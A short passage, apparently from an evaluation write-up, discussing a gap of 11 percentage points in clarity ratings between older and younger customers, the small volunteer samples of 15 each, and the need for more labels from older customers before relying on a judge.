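On the clarity ratings, averaging the two age groups would have given 75.5% and hidden a gap of 11 percentage points. Older customers agree with one another almost as often as younger ones do, so less consistent labels do not explain the gap. But each group has only 15 people, all of whom volunteered quickly, and a few unusual raters could account for part of the gap. The developer should collect labels from more older customers before relying on the judge to decide what is clear to them.
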